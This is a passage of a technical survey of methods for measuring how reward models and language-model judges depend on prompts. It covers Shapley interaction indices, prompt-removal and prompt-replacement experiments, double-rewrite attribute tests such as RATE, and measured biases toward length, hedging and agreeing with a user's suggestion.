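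SHAP-IQ calculates the terms for the smallest and largest groups exactly, as far as the budget allows. It samples the remaining groups and divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing it. The estimates are correct on average, and the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ² / (Kε²), where K is the number of samples and σ² is the variance of the sampled terms. For instance, if σ is 2 points, 320 samples keep the error within half a point with at least 95% probability. The method works for all three indices because it requires only linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

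Tsai and colleagues counted the model scores needed to estimate pair interactions in 15-word movie reviews, for which an exact calculation takes 32,768 scores. To bring the average squared error below 0.001, they needed about 890 scores for Faith-Shap, 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random word orders, so the differences partly reflect the estimation methods.

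Randomness in the scores increases the computation needed. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value assumes the same input always gives the same output, which language models usually don't do. A reward model normally meets this assumption, but a language model that writes out its judgement may not. A joint dividend combines four scores, so if each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the dividend's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points.

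### Applications to rewards and judges

Few published studies apply these methods to reward models or language-model judges. The ones below assign credit to parts of a response, checklist items or competing answers, and none calculates an interaction index between a prompt and a response.

The most direct application of Shapley values to a reward model is a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a language model one score at the end of a response, which makes it hard to tell which words contributed to it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the score among words, phrases or sentences by their Shapley values and gives the language model each share as a reward when it finishes that piece. To reduce computation, it uses *Owen values*, a variant that groups related pieces and, when computing a piece's value, adds or removes the other groups only as whole blocks.

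| Task | Average reward, ordinary training | Average reward, equal split among tokens | Average reward, Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the reward models used in training, so they mainly show that the method optimises better. As a separate check, Cao and colleagues had other language models compare the outputs. These judges preferred the new method to ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for answers to instructions.

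The shares are less useful as an explanation of the reward model. Cao and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, so each phrase's share mixes its general appeal with its suitability for that prompt. They replaced missing phrases with blanks, and they set the value of an empty response to 0 instead of scoring it with the reward model. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would therefore add 2 points to each phrase's share in a five-phrase response, even though it wouldn't change any comparison between responses.

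*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among several candidate answers that a language model offers together. The set's reward is the reward of its best member. A candidate with no reward of its own gets nothing, and two equally good candidates would get half each.

For judges that use checklists, the calculation can be exact and take little compute. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, studied language models that answer yes or no to each check and pass an output only if every answer is yes. The players are the checks, and v(S) is 1 if any check in S fails the output and 0 otherwise. If k checks fail it, each gets 1/k and the rest get 0. "Absent" has a natural meaning here because a developer can delete a check. The calculation assumes that deleting one doesn't change the judge's other answers. In their tests, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed with the length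 of the checklist, about as many as changed when they reran the judge.

Asgari and colleagues then asked language models to review and improve checklists for grading security reports. The models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report. Only 2 of the 186 had ever failed a correct report. The number of unique catches is important here because equal shares hide redundancy. If three checks all fail the same flawed report, each gets 1/3, but deleting any one of them changes no verdict. After two are deleted, only the third still catches the report. The researchers therefore recommend recalculating after every accepted change.

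*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to the sentences in about 6,000 segments of classroom transcripts. Fine-tuned and prompted language models scored each segment for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Deleting the sentences with high Shapley values typically changed the predicted scores more than deleting the sentences that language models cited in their explanations. This test somewhat favours Shapley values, since they are averages of the effects of removing text.

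An approach from outside language models may suit preference data better. Hu and colleagues explain the strength of a preference between two items, instead of a score for each, and define one game for the items' features and another for the context. In the four-cell example, the reward gap in favour of sobriety averages 2. The context game would start from that average and attribute 4 to the bereavement prompt, whose gap is 6, and −4 to the casual request. The term c(x) cancels from both gaps, so it can't affect the result.

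Hu and colleagues tried this on 95,359 professional tennis matches, where the context included the court surface and whether the match was indoors. They found no clear effect of context across all the matches, but in the matches Novak Djokovic lost, he appeared weaker on clay and indoors. The finding about Djokovic is tentative because the underlying model predicted winners only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.58 (0.5 is chance).

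## Experiments that remove or replace the prompt

A more direct way to measure how much a score depends on the prompt is to keep the response, change the prompt and score the pair again. Some researchers remove the prompt and compute r(∅, y), where ∅ is an empty prompt. Others replace it with another prompt x′ and compute r(x′, y). These two experiments can give very different impressions of how much the same reward model depends on the prompt.

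### Mathematics solutions without their questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were Llama-based models with 8 billion. Three are *process reward models*, which score a solution step by step, and the researchers used the score of the last step. The fourth is an *outcome reward model*, which scores the solution as a whole. Both kinds estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so their scores don't have the arbitrary prompt term of Bradley–Terry scores.

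For the main measurement, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each question in four collections of problems, which ranged from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench). The researchers scored every solution with the smaller Skywork model, changed the input, scored it again and recorded the absolute difference. They made four kinds of change:

- removing the question;
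- shuffling the questions, so that each solution appeared with the question from another problem;
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones;
- cutting the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than replacing the whole question by shuffling, especially on GSM8K. This is surprising, but perhaps the model detects a contradiction more easily when the rest of the question matches the solution. Removing the question had the smallest effect of the three changes. Cutting the solution down to its final answer altered the scores more than the other cuts to the solution did.

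Xu and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four collections. The first two columns use 16 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and the last two use 8 per problem from a general 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model received | Qwen writer, Skywork 1.5B | Qwen writer, Skywork 7B | Llama writer, outcome model | Llama writer, process model |
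|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of steps cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, last half of steps cut | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

In the first column, removing the question lowers the score by only 0.4 points. But the reward model adds only 2.1 points in the first place, because the Qwen model already solves most of the problems it can solve. The Llama model leaves more room for improvement, and the outcome model adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the question accounts for more than a quarter of the benefit. With the wrong question, the benefit disappears.

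### Why removal and replacement disagree

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that the models' understanding of the problem has been overstated. The small effect of removing the question is weak evidence for this, because a solution often restates its question. For example, a reader can check "Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs, so she has 36 eggs" without seeing the question. If Anna buys 5 boxes in the question, the solution is wrong, and a perfect checker that saw the question would score it much lower. A perfect checker would also react little to a missing question and strongly to altered numbers.

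Prompts and responses also overlap outside mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap by training a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone.

In the four-cell example, the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose the sober reply mentions the death, and the reward model gives it 4 points when there is no prompt. Removing the bereavement message then leaves the score at 4, while replacing it with the casual request lowers the score to 2. An auditor who only removed prompts would conclude that this score doesn't depend on the prompt. Removal measures what the prompt adds to the information already in the response, while replacement also measures what happens when the two conflict.

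Best-of-N selection is also a limited test of removing the question, because every candidate attempts the same question and the reward model never has to reject a good solution to a different problem. Removal should matter most when a solution is coherent but based on a misreading of the question. Weak language models probably misread questions more often, which may be why removal hurt performance more with the Llama writer.

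### Reward gaps under other prompts

Mao and colleagues found that the reward gaps of one openly available model, QRM-Llama3-8B, stayed centred on their original values when random prompts replaced the real ones. The model's developers had trained it on both datasets that supplied the response pairs and prompts.

The average gap over random prompts is approximately the context-free difference between the two responses, so if a pair's own gap is close to that average, the interaction contributes little to the pair's gap. Mao and colleagues say that the response dominates the gap, which fairly describes this model on these data. But the model was trained on these pairs, and its scores might depend more on the prompt for responses outside its training data.

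The result doesn't show how often the model's preference reverses, because Mao and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of the gaps under random prompts but don't count changes of sign. Suppose a pair's gap is 2 under its own prompt and averages 2 under other prompts. If the gaps under other prompts follow a normal distribution, about 2% of them are negative when the standard deviation is 1, and about 31% are negative when it is 4.

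It is also unclear how many gaps should reverse. If two bread recipes appear under a question about tax, neither answers it, and an annotator might call them equally bad or still prefer the clearer one. Mao and colleagues warn of "catastrophic results" when the model evaluates new pairs, and illustrate this with a schematic case in which the correct preference depends on the prompt. Random substitution produces few such cases, because most random prompts are unrelated to either response.

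### Responses moved to other prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a larger set of replacement experiments. Their main analysis covers six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on comparisons (two Skywork models and Tulu 3) and three on ratings (ArmoRM, URM and DPA). They used the validation sets of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts with two responses each) and its predecessor HelpSteer (378 prompts with four responses each). People had rated all the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

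They scored each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt, four other random prompts, the four most similar prompts in the dataset, three related tasks written by a language model, and three paraphrases of the original prompt. The table gives the average fall in score, in standard deviations of the model's original scores. For paraphrases, it gives the average absolute change.

| Reward model | Random prompts | Most similar prompts | Related tasks | Paraphrases | Own prompt beats all four random ones |
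|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 | 99% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 98% |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 88% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 | 99% |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 | 99% |
| DPA | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 94% |

If the models ignored the prompt, the last column would be about 20%. Paraphrasing the prompt has little effect, which shows that the models respond more to the prompt's meaning than to its wording.

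The fall for random prompts mainly reflects the interaction. Moving a response from x to x′ changes its score partly because the prompt effects differ, by a(x) − a(x′). With random replacements, these differences cancel on average because each prompt is equally likely to be the original or the replacement. They need not cancel for related tasks, which a language model wrote. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by scoring one stock reply under each original prompt and its three related tasks. The original would win about 25% of the time by chance, but it won 47% of the time with the Llama-based Skywork model and 43% with DPA. Part of those two models' penalty for related tasks therefore comes from the prompts themselves.

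Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted one model to all the scores, with separate terms for the prompt, the response and whether the two belonged together. Whether they belonged together had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response.

This is compatible with the finding that responses dominate the reward gap. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under an unrelated one. Both lose 4 points for being off topic, so the interaction is large, but the gap between them is 2 under either prompt. The interaction would account for a high share of the variance over shuffled pairs, but most of that share might come from this shared penalty, which doesn't affect the choice between two relevant responses.

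Whether gaps persist when the prompt changes depends on the model and the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how well each model's scores followed the human ratings among responses to the same HelpSteer prompt. In the table below, 0.39 means a response rated one standard deviation higher scores 0.39 standard deviations higher. For the middle column, they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, which is close to removing the prompt.

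| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic instruction | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Under random prompts, three of the six models gave lower average scores to the responses that people rated higher, possibly because a good answer is more specific and therefore more obviously off topic when paired with a different prompt. On HelpSteer2, all six relationships weakened but stayed positive. ArmoRM and DPA, which kept the strongest positive relationships in the last column, list HelpSteer among their training data. This might help explain why QRM's gaps persisted on its own training data, although Tulu 3 also kept a positive relationship and does not list HelpSteer.

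The middle column also suggests that the results for mathematics don't extend to ordinary conversation. Without the questions, the mathematics models still picked good solutions, whereas these models mostly or entirely lost the ability to tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones. A solution contains much of the evidence that it is correct, but a three-sentence summary may be helpful only because the user asked for three sentences. Removing even part of a prompt can change the score considerably. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message in longer conversations, the final response's score changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

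### How much scores vary between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share was 34% to 64% for the six models and about zero for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, it was 45% to 65% for the 18 publicly released models they tested and 26% for the human ratings.

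This share includes both the prompt's main effect and differences between the responses to different prompts. When the researchers replaced every HelpSteer2 prompt with the same generic instruction, 44% to 59% of the variation still lay between the groups of responses that had originally shared a prompt. The instruction was constant, so this variation must come from the responses. For some models, though, the groups ranked very differently after the change. The correlation between a group's average score under the original prompt and under the generic instruction ranged from 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model to 0.81 for Tulu 3.

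The differences between prompts in average score partly track human ratings, even though comparisons leave each prompt's score level undetermined. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the generic instruction replaced the prompts, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

The researchers then removed the differences in score level between prompts by subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt. But when they kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the selected responses were on average 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful than those selected with the original scores. The prompts' score levels therefore contained information that was useful for filtering.

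### Small changes to the prompt

A response to one prompt can also be a realistic response to another if the prompts differ very little. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They sampled responses to both versions and scored every response under both. The scores fill a two-by-two table like the four-cell example, but here all four prompt-response pairings could plausibly occur in practice.

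The Skywork reward model that Demir and colleagues tested gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person, which is a prompt effect. The difference was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts, which is an interaction. Only the interaction can affect the reinforcement learning method they used, because that method compares each response with others to the same prompt. They warn that if a reward model prefers different qualities under the two versions of a prompt, the language model can learn to answer them differently.

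### Language models as judges

A language model that writes out a rating might depend on the prompt more than a reward model with a numerical head does. Mao and colleagues suggest this for judges that read the prompt and both responses together, but they didn't test such judges because their verdicts can change with the order of the responses.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three open language models as judges that rated one response at a time from 1 to 5. Moving HelpSteer responses to random prompts lowered the judges' ratings by 2.06 to 2.92 standard deviations. On the same data, the six main reward models' scores fell by 1.19 to 3.95 standard deviations, so the judges' sensitivity to the prompt was within the reward models' range. The judges rated 86% to 96% of responses higher with the original prompt than with any of the four replacements.

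The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 the generic instruction. The share of variation between the original groups of responses changed by no more than about 0.06. That share can stay the same while the scores of individual responses change, so this result doesn't show that the two judges ignored the prompt.

### Scores the models rarely trained on

The score of a mismatched pair is usually an extrapolation. It is still a fact about the model, and an auditor can measure it as precisely as any other score, but it may depend on details of training that have little effect on the scores of realistic pairs.

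Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs of responses with different loss functions, using five random seeds for each. One version was trained on the full ratings and another only on which response in each pair was better. The two predicted human preferences about equally well on unseen pairs, with accuracies of 74.5% and 75.3%. Their average penalties for random prompts were 2.75 and 1.95 standard deviations, and every seed of the first version had a larger penalty than any seed of the second. Shuffling the prompts would distinguish these models even though a standard accuracy test would not, but the human preferences in the data don't determine which penalty is right.

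The penalties can also depend on formatting. Chat software normally adds a marker at the end of a response, and many reward models calculate the score from the network's internal state at that point. When the researchers left the marker out, URM's penalty for random prompts fell from 3.25 standard deviations to 0.28, and that of the Qwen-based Skywork model fell from 3.16 to 0.51. An auditor who left it out by mistake could conclude that the prompt barely affects a model's score. Mao and colleagues avoided reward models whose score is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under two language models, because they considered such scores too unstable for mismatched pairs.

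Random replacement is therefore most useful for detecting a model that barely uses the prompt. It is less useful for finding the mistakes a language model might exploit during training, because those usually involve on-topic responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to such cases by pairing responses with sub-questions of their original prompts. The penalty shrank to between 0.70 and 1.29 standard deviations, and responses scored higher with the original prompt only 69% to 79% of the time. Some of these results may be correct, since a full answer can also serve someone who asked a narrower question. A model could also penalise off-topic responses, such as a recipe in reply to a tax question, and still give a high score to an inappropriate on-topic one, such as a joke in reply to a message about a bereavement.

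## Experiments that vary the response

Researchers replace the prompt to measure how much a score depends on context. To find which qualities of a response raise its score, they keep the prompt and change one attribute of the response, such as its length, politeness or sentiment. The change in score estimates that attribute's effect.

### Why a correlation misleads

An easier method is to label existing responses as having the attribute or not, and compare the average scores of the two groups. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that if the negative film reviews in a collection also contain more typos, the comparison counts the penalty for typos as a reward for positive sentiment. Prompts can also distort the comparison, because long answers tend to follow different questions from short ones. The difference between the averages then includes differences in the undetermined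 prompt term c(x).

Lengthening a response can have a different effect from the one that the correlation between length and score suggests. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models, including a Llama-based Skywork model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat, this model's scores rise with response length (rank correlation 0.27). But when a language model padded correct answers to arithmetic questions, the Skywork model became less likely to score them above an incorrect answer. Perhaps the longer responses in the benchmark are better in other ways, or perhaps length raises scores on some tasks and lowers them on others, but the correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

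### Rewriting a response twice

RATE estimates the effect of an attribute by having a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite each response. For a positive film review, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o makes the review negative, under instructions to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o makes the result positive again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the negative one from the score of the positive one.

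The original's score plays no part. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The estimated effect for one response is then

δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute,

δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

Both scores use the same prompt, so c(x) cancels.

The second rewrite is necessary because GPT-4o also changes things it was told to leave alone, such as typos, which it nearly always corrects. If the original were compared with a single rewrite, the difference in score would include the effect of these corrections. RATE avoids this by comparing two rewrites, which have both been through the corrections. The table shows three of the paper's examples. The film review comes from a test of whether the text starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. The other two test length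 and use scores from ArmoRM, whose scale is much smaller.

| Original text | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with typos, starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Short answer on solid-state drives | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Short answer on aluminium foil | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | +0.017 | −0.009 |

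Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples for length. The average effect in these examples is about +0.019 with a single rewrite and +0.002 with RATE. Most of the apparent reward for length in this small sample therefore comes from other changes GPT-4o made when rewriting. RATE's effect is negative in three of the eight examples, although rewriting errors could account for that.

In the vowel test, the researchers added more and more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite and correlational estimates grew more negative. They then applied RATE to leading reward models, measuring the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment on film reviews, forum answers and chatbot responses. The correlational method gave much larger effects than RATE for the first three attributes and smaller ones for sentiment.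 One of the models, OffsetBias, was built to correct several biases of an earlier model, including one towards length. RATE's estimates indicate that it reduced the length bias less than the correlations suggest, and that the changes may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o rewrites the attribute. The other is that the reward is a sum,

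r = R₁(prompt, attribute, preserved features) + R₂(prompt, altered features),

where the altered features are those that rewriting may change by accident, such as typos. The attribute may interact with the prompt or with preserved features such as the topic. It may not interact with the altered features.

Suppose politeness adds 3 points in clean text but only 1 point in text with typos, and half of the responses have typos. The true average effect is 2. Since GPT-4o corrects the typos, RATE compares only clean texts and gives an estimate of 3. If the first assumption still holds, RATE measures the effect of the attribute on text in GPT-4o's style. That may be close enough for an auditor whose responses already read like GPT-4o's, but less so for one studying hurried forum posts. The formula for r also rules out interactions between preserved and altered features. This is stricter than necessary,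 because those interactions cancel on average when the auditor subtracts one rewrite from the other.

The first assumption fails when a rewrite changes the meaning in one direction only. When asked to make a response more negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" provide into a list of what it is "unable to" provide. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE's estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.070, but the negative version is false or absurd as well as negative. Rewriting twice doesn't help because the second rewrite removes the error along with the negative tone.

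### An average over prompts and other attributes

Even with perfect rewrites, RATE's main output is the average of δ over all the prompts and responses in a dataset, and this average may not mean much when there are interactions. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and for those that didn't.

In the four-cell example, suppose the two prompts are equally common and 90% of replies suit their prompt. Most sober replies then answer a bereavement message, so the average effect of sobriety among them is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2. Among humorous replies, most of which answer casual requests, the effect is −1.2. The overall average effect is 2, but comparing the mean scores of sober and humorous replies gives 0.4.

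Reber and colleagues observe that the two averages can differ substantially in practice, and compare this to the asymmetry between gains and losses in human preferences. But a reward model scores each text separately, with no record of which version came first. If the rewrites are good, the averages can therefore differ only because of an interaction, in which the effect depends on prompts or other attributes that differ between the two groups.

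A stable overall average is weaker evidence that interactions are absent. In another test, the researchers resampled HelpSteer so that helpfulness and complexity were increasingly correlated, and RATE's estimate for helpfulness stayed nearly constant, which shows that RATE resists confounding. But every resampled dataset was half complex and half simple, so the average would have stayed constant even if helpfulness raised the reward far more in complex responses.

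Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. They counted how often preference models gave the higher score to the version with more of the attribute, which was 89.5% of the time for lists and 60.1% for length. A fixed bonus for length would make its rate 100%, so the lower rate suggests that the effect of length changes sign from query to query, though imperfect rewrites must also contribute. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons overall. For reward models, the figure was about 15% for lists and over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

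These figures can't be used to rank the attributes, because the queries differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery on queries that express an opinion and vagueness mostly on questions about language-processing research, where vague answers are especially unhelpful. The models might treat vagueness differently in small talk.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewriting requires researchers to choose a list of attributes in advance. In their 2025 study of one-word answers, Christian and colleagues avoided this by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma) as an answer to the "greatest thing" question.

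Two models from the same developer gave different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. To compare the models with people, the researchers took over 7,000 items, such as "Gravity" and "Sliced bread", that visitors to a website had ranked through pairwise votes, and asked the ten models for the greatest "thing, person, or concept". Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation, averaged 0.55 between pairs of models and was 0.29 between the models and the human ranking. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320.

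Some differences between reward models come from their base models. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models while controlling the preference data, and the value differences persisted. They traced these differences to the probabilities the pretrained language models assign to words.

The effect of a word's sentiment depends strongly on the prompt. Positive words scored higher when the question asked for the "greatest" or "best" thing, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the "worst". Nine of ten models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones for "best", and eight of ten did so for "greatest". For "worst", five of ten showed the opposite pattern.

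These are interactions, but some tokens scored high or low under both framings. To separate the two patterns, the researchers took the sum and the difference of each token's scores for "best" and "worst". With equal weight on the two prompts, half the sum gives the token's main effect, apart from a constant, and half the difference gives its interaction. Tokens with high sums include "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. In a search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, the word "Jews" appeared for both "greatest" and "worst". Low scores for both suggest that the model penalises mention of the group in either context, whereas a low score for "greatest" alone could be read as contempt.

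The overvaluation of frequent words is a less clear case. The researchers regressed scores on the logarithm of each word's frequency in English and counted the models with a significantly positive slope.

| Question asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 models | 5 of 10 |
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

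Before the adjustment, the bonus for common words seems not to depend on the question. Afterwards, the bonus is widespread only for the "worst" question. Positive words are more frequent in English, which probably explains much of the original result for "best".

All three questions also ask for a superlative in one word, so "context-free" has a narrow meaning here. A code fragment is a bad answer to all three but could be the right answer to a programmer's question.

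### The same attribute in different comparisons

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) studied which changes would reverse a reward model's choice between two responses. For each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness, they used GPT-4o to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. They recorded how often changing each attribute reversed the order of the two scores, and ranked the attributes by this *flip rate*.

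The ranking of attributes depended on which response GPT-4o changed. For one small reward model, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the dataset. Two models with the same architecture but different training data had similar rankings on HelpSteer2 (0.71 when GPT-4o worsened the higher-scoring response), but not on a dataset of harmful requests (0.16). Only one of them was trained on that dataset, and harmlessness was among the attributes that most often changed its choices.

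However, a flip rate is an imperfect measure of an attribute's effect because it also depends on the original gap between the scores. A change worth 2 points reverses a gap of 1 but not a gap of 3, so flip rates can differ between datasets even if the effect is constant. GPT-4o was also instructed to make the response better or worse overall, which could lead it to change other attributes, and there was no second rewrite to cancel those changes.

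In one example, the prompt asked for help with betting on dog fights, and the preferred response avoided answering. OffsetBias scored this response higher when "the hell" was added, but lower when it was edited to call the user an "irresponsible gambler". Both edits are disrespectful, so a single number for "disrespect" would describe neither well.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling something a bias. The reward model must disagree with a human preference, and the proposed explanation must pass a counterfactual test in both directions. The method searches 50 response pairs per reward model for candidates. A candidate can qualify on a single pair, so passing doesn't show that the attribute has the same effect elsewhere.

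Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, treat context dependence as a statistical question: does a given kind of change make a reward model less reliable? They use ten kinds of change, covering noise in users' prompts and stylistic variation in responses. For each pair of responses, they calculate the model's confidence in the better one, σ(reward gap), before and after the change. If the falls in confidence are Δ₁, …, Δ_N, the effect size is

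mean(Δ) / standard deviation(Δ).

To see whether the average fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the Δs many times, recalculating the test statistic each time. A model fails if the result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the auditor chose.

This can show that a model is reliable with tidy prompts but not with messy ones. Within each kind of change, though, it tests only the average effect. If a new format lowered confidence by 0.3 on half of the pairs and raised it by 0.3 on the rest, the mean would be zero and the model would normally pass. Using confidence also creates removable interactions. A 2-point drop in the gap lowers confidence from 0.998 to 0.982 if the gap was 6, but from 0.73 to 0.27 if it was 1.

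### Varying two attributes together

A factorial experiment measures the interaction between two attributes directly by scoring all four combinations. Fein and colleagues come closest, but they report how often one response beats another, which doesn't give the size of an interaction in reward points.

Their test of length and correctness uses arithmetic questions with three kinds of answer: a concise correct one (171 words on average), a padded correct one (477) and an incorrect one (184). DeBERTa, an older and smaller reward model, chose the correct answer over the incorrect one at about chance when the correct answer was concise, and much more often when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, which chose the correct answer more often when it was concise, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length.

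The design can't show whether length interacts with correctness, because it has no padded incorrect answer. Suppose a model gives 5 points to the concise correct answer, 3 to the padded correct one and 4 to the concise incorrect one. If a padded incorrect answer would get 2, padding lowers the score by 2 points whether or not the answer is correct. If it would get 4, padding lowers the score only when the answer is correct.

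A test of hedging does include all four combinations. The researchers scored correct and incorrect answers to questions from four benchmarks, with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start. They argue that a reward model should prefer, in order, a direct correct answer, a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a direct incorrect one. Hedging should therefore never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one. An additive model can satisfy this only if it gives hedging no weight, so any useful response to hedging requires an interaction.

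All five models tended to prefer the direct answer even when it was wrong. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The desired interaction was too weak to reverse the general penalty for hedging.

Another of their tests roughly measures such an interaction. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest score. If a model just gave a bonus for "high", its preferred label would be unrelated to whether it had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation between the two was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.18 for a Qwen-based one and zero for DeBERTa. The best of these models therefore responds to more than the label, but only modestly.

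The largest context effects came from what the user said. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each model scored the correct answer highest and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user.

| Reward model | User suggests the correct answer | User suggests an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 96% | 24% |
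| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 99.6% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

An incorrect suggestion changes the preferred answer on roughly a quarter to three fifths of the questions the model had got right. The answers are the same in each case, so this is an interaction between the prompt and the response.

A fixed bonus for agreeing with the user explains only some of these results. It could never make a correct answer lose when the user suggests that answer, and AllenAI's model almost fits this pattern. But DeBERTa stopped favoring the correct answer on 40% of the questions when the user suggested it, so the suggestion must also affect its scores in some other way.

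## Training methods that separate prompt-free from prompt-related reward

Each response in a preference dataset usually occurs with only one prompt, so a reward model can fit the data while making little use of the prompts. Mao and colleagues developed a training method intended to prevent this. It estimates how much of the reward gap between two responses the model would assign regardless of the prompt, and delays training on pairs for which that amount is already large. Other researchers have developed different methods with similar goals, but they disagree about what a reward model should ignore.

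### A split based on preference probabilities

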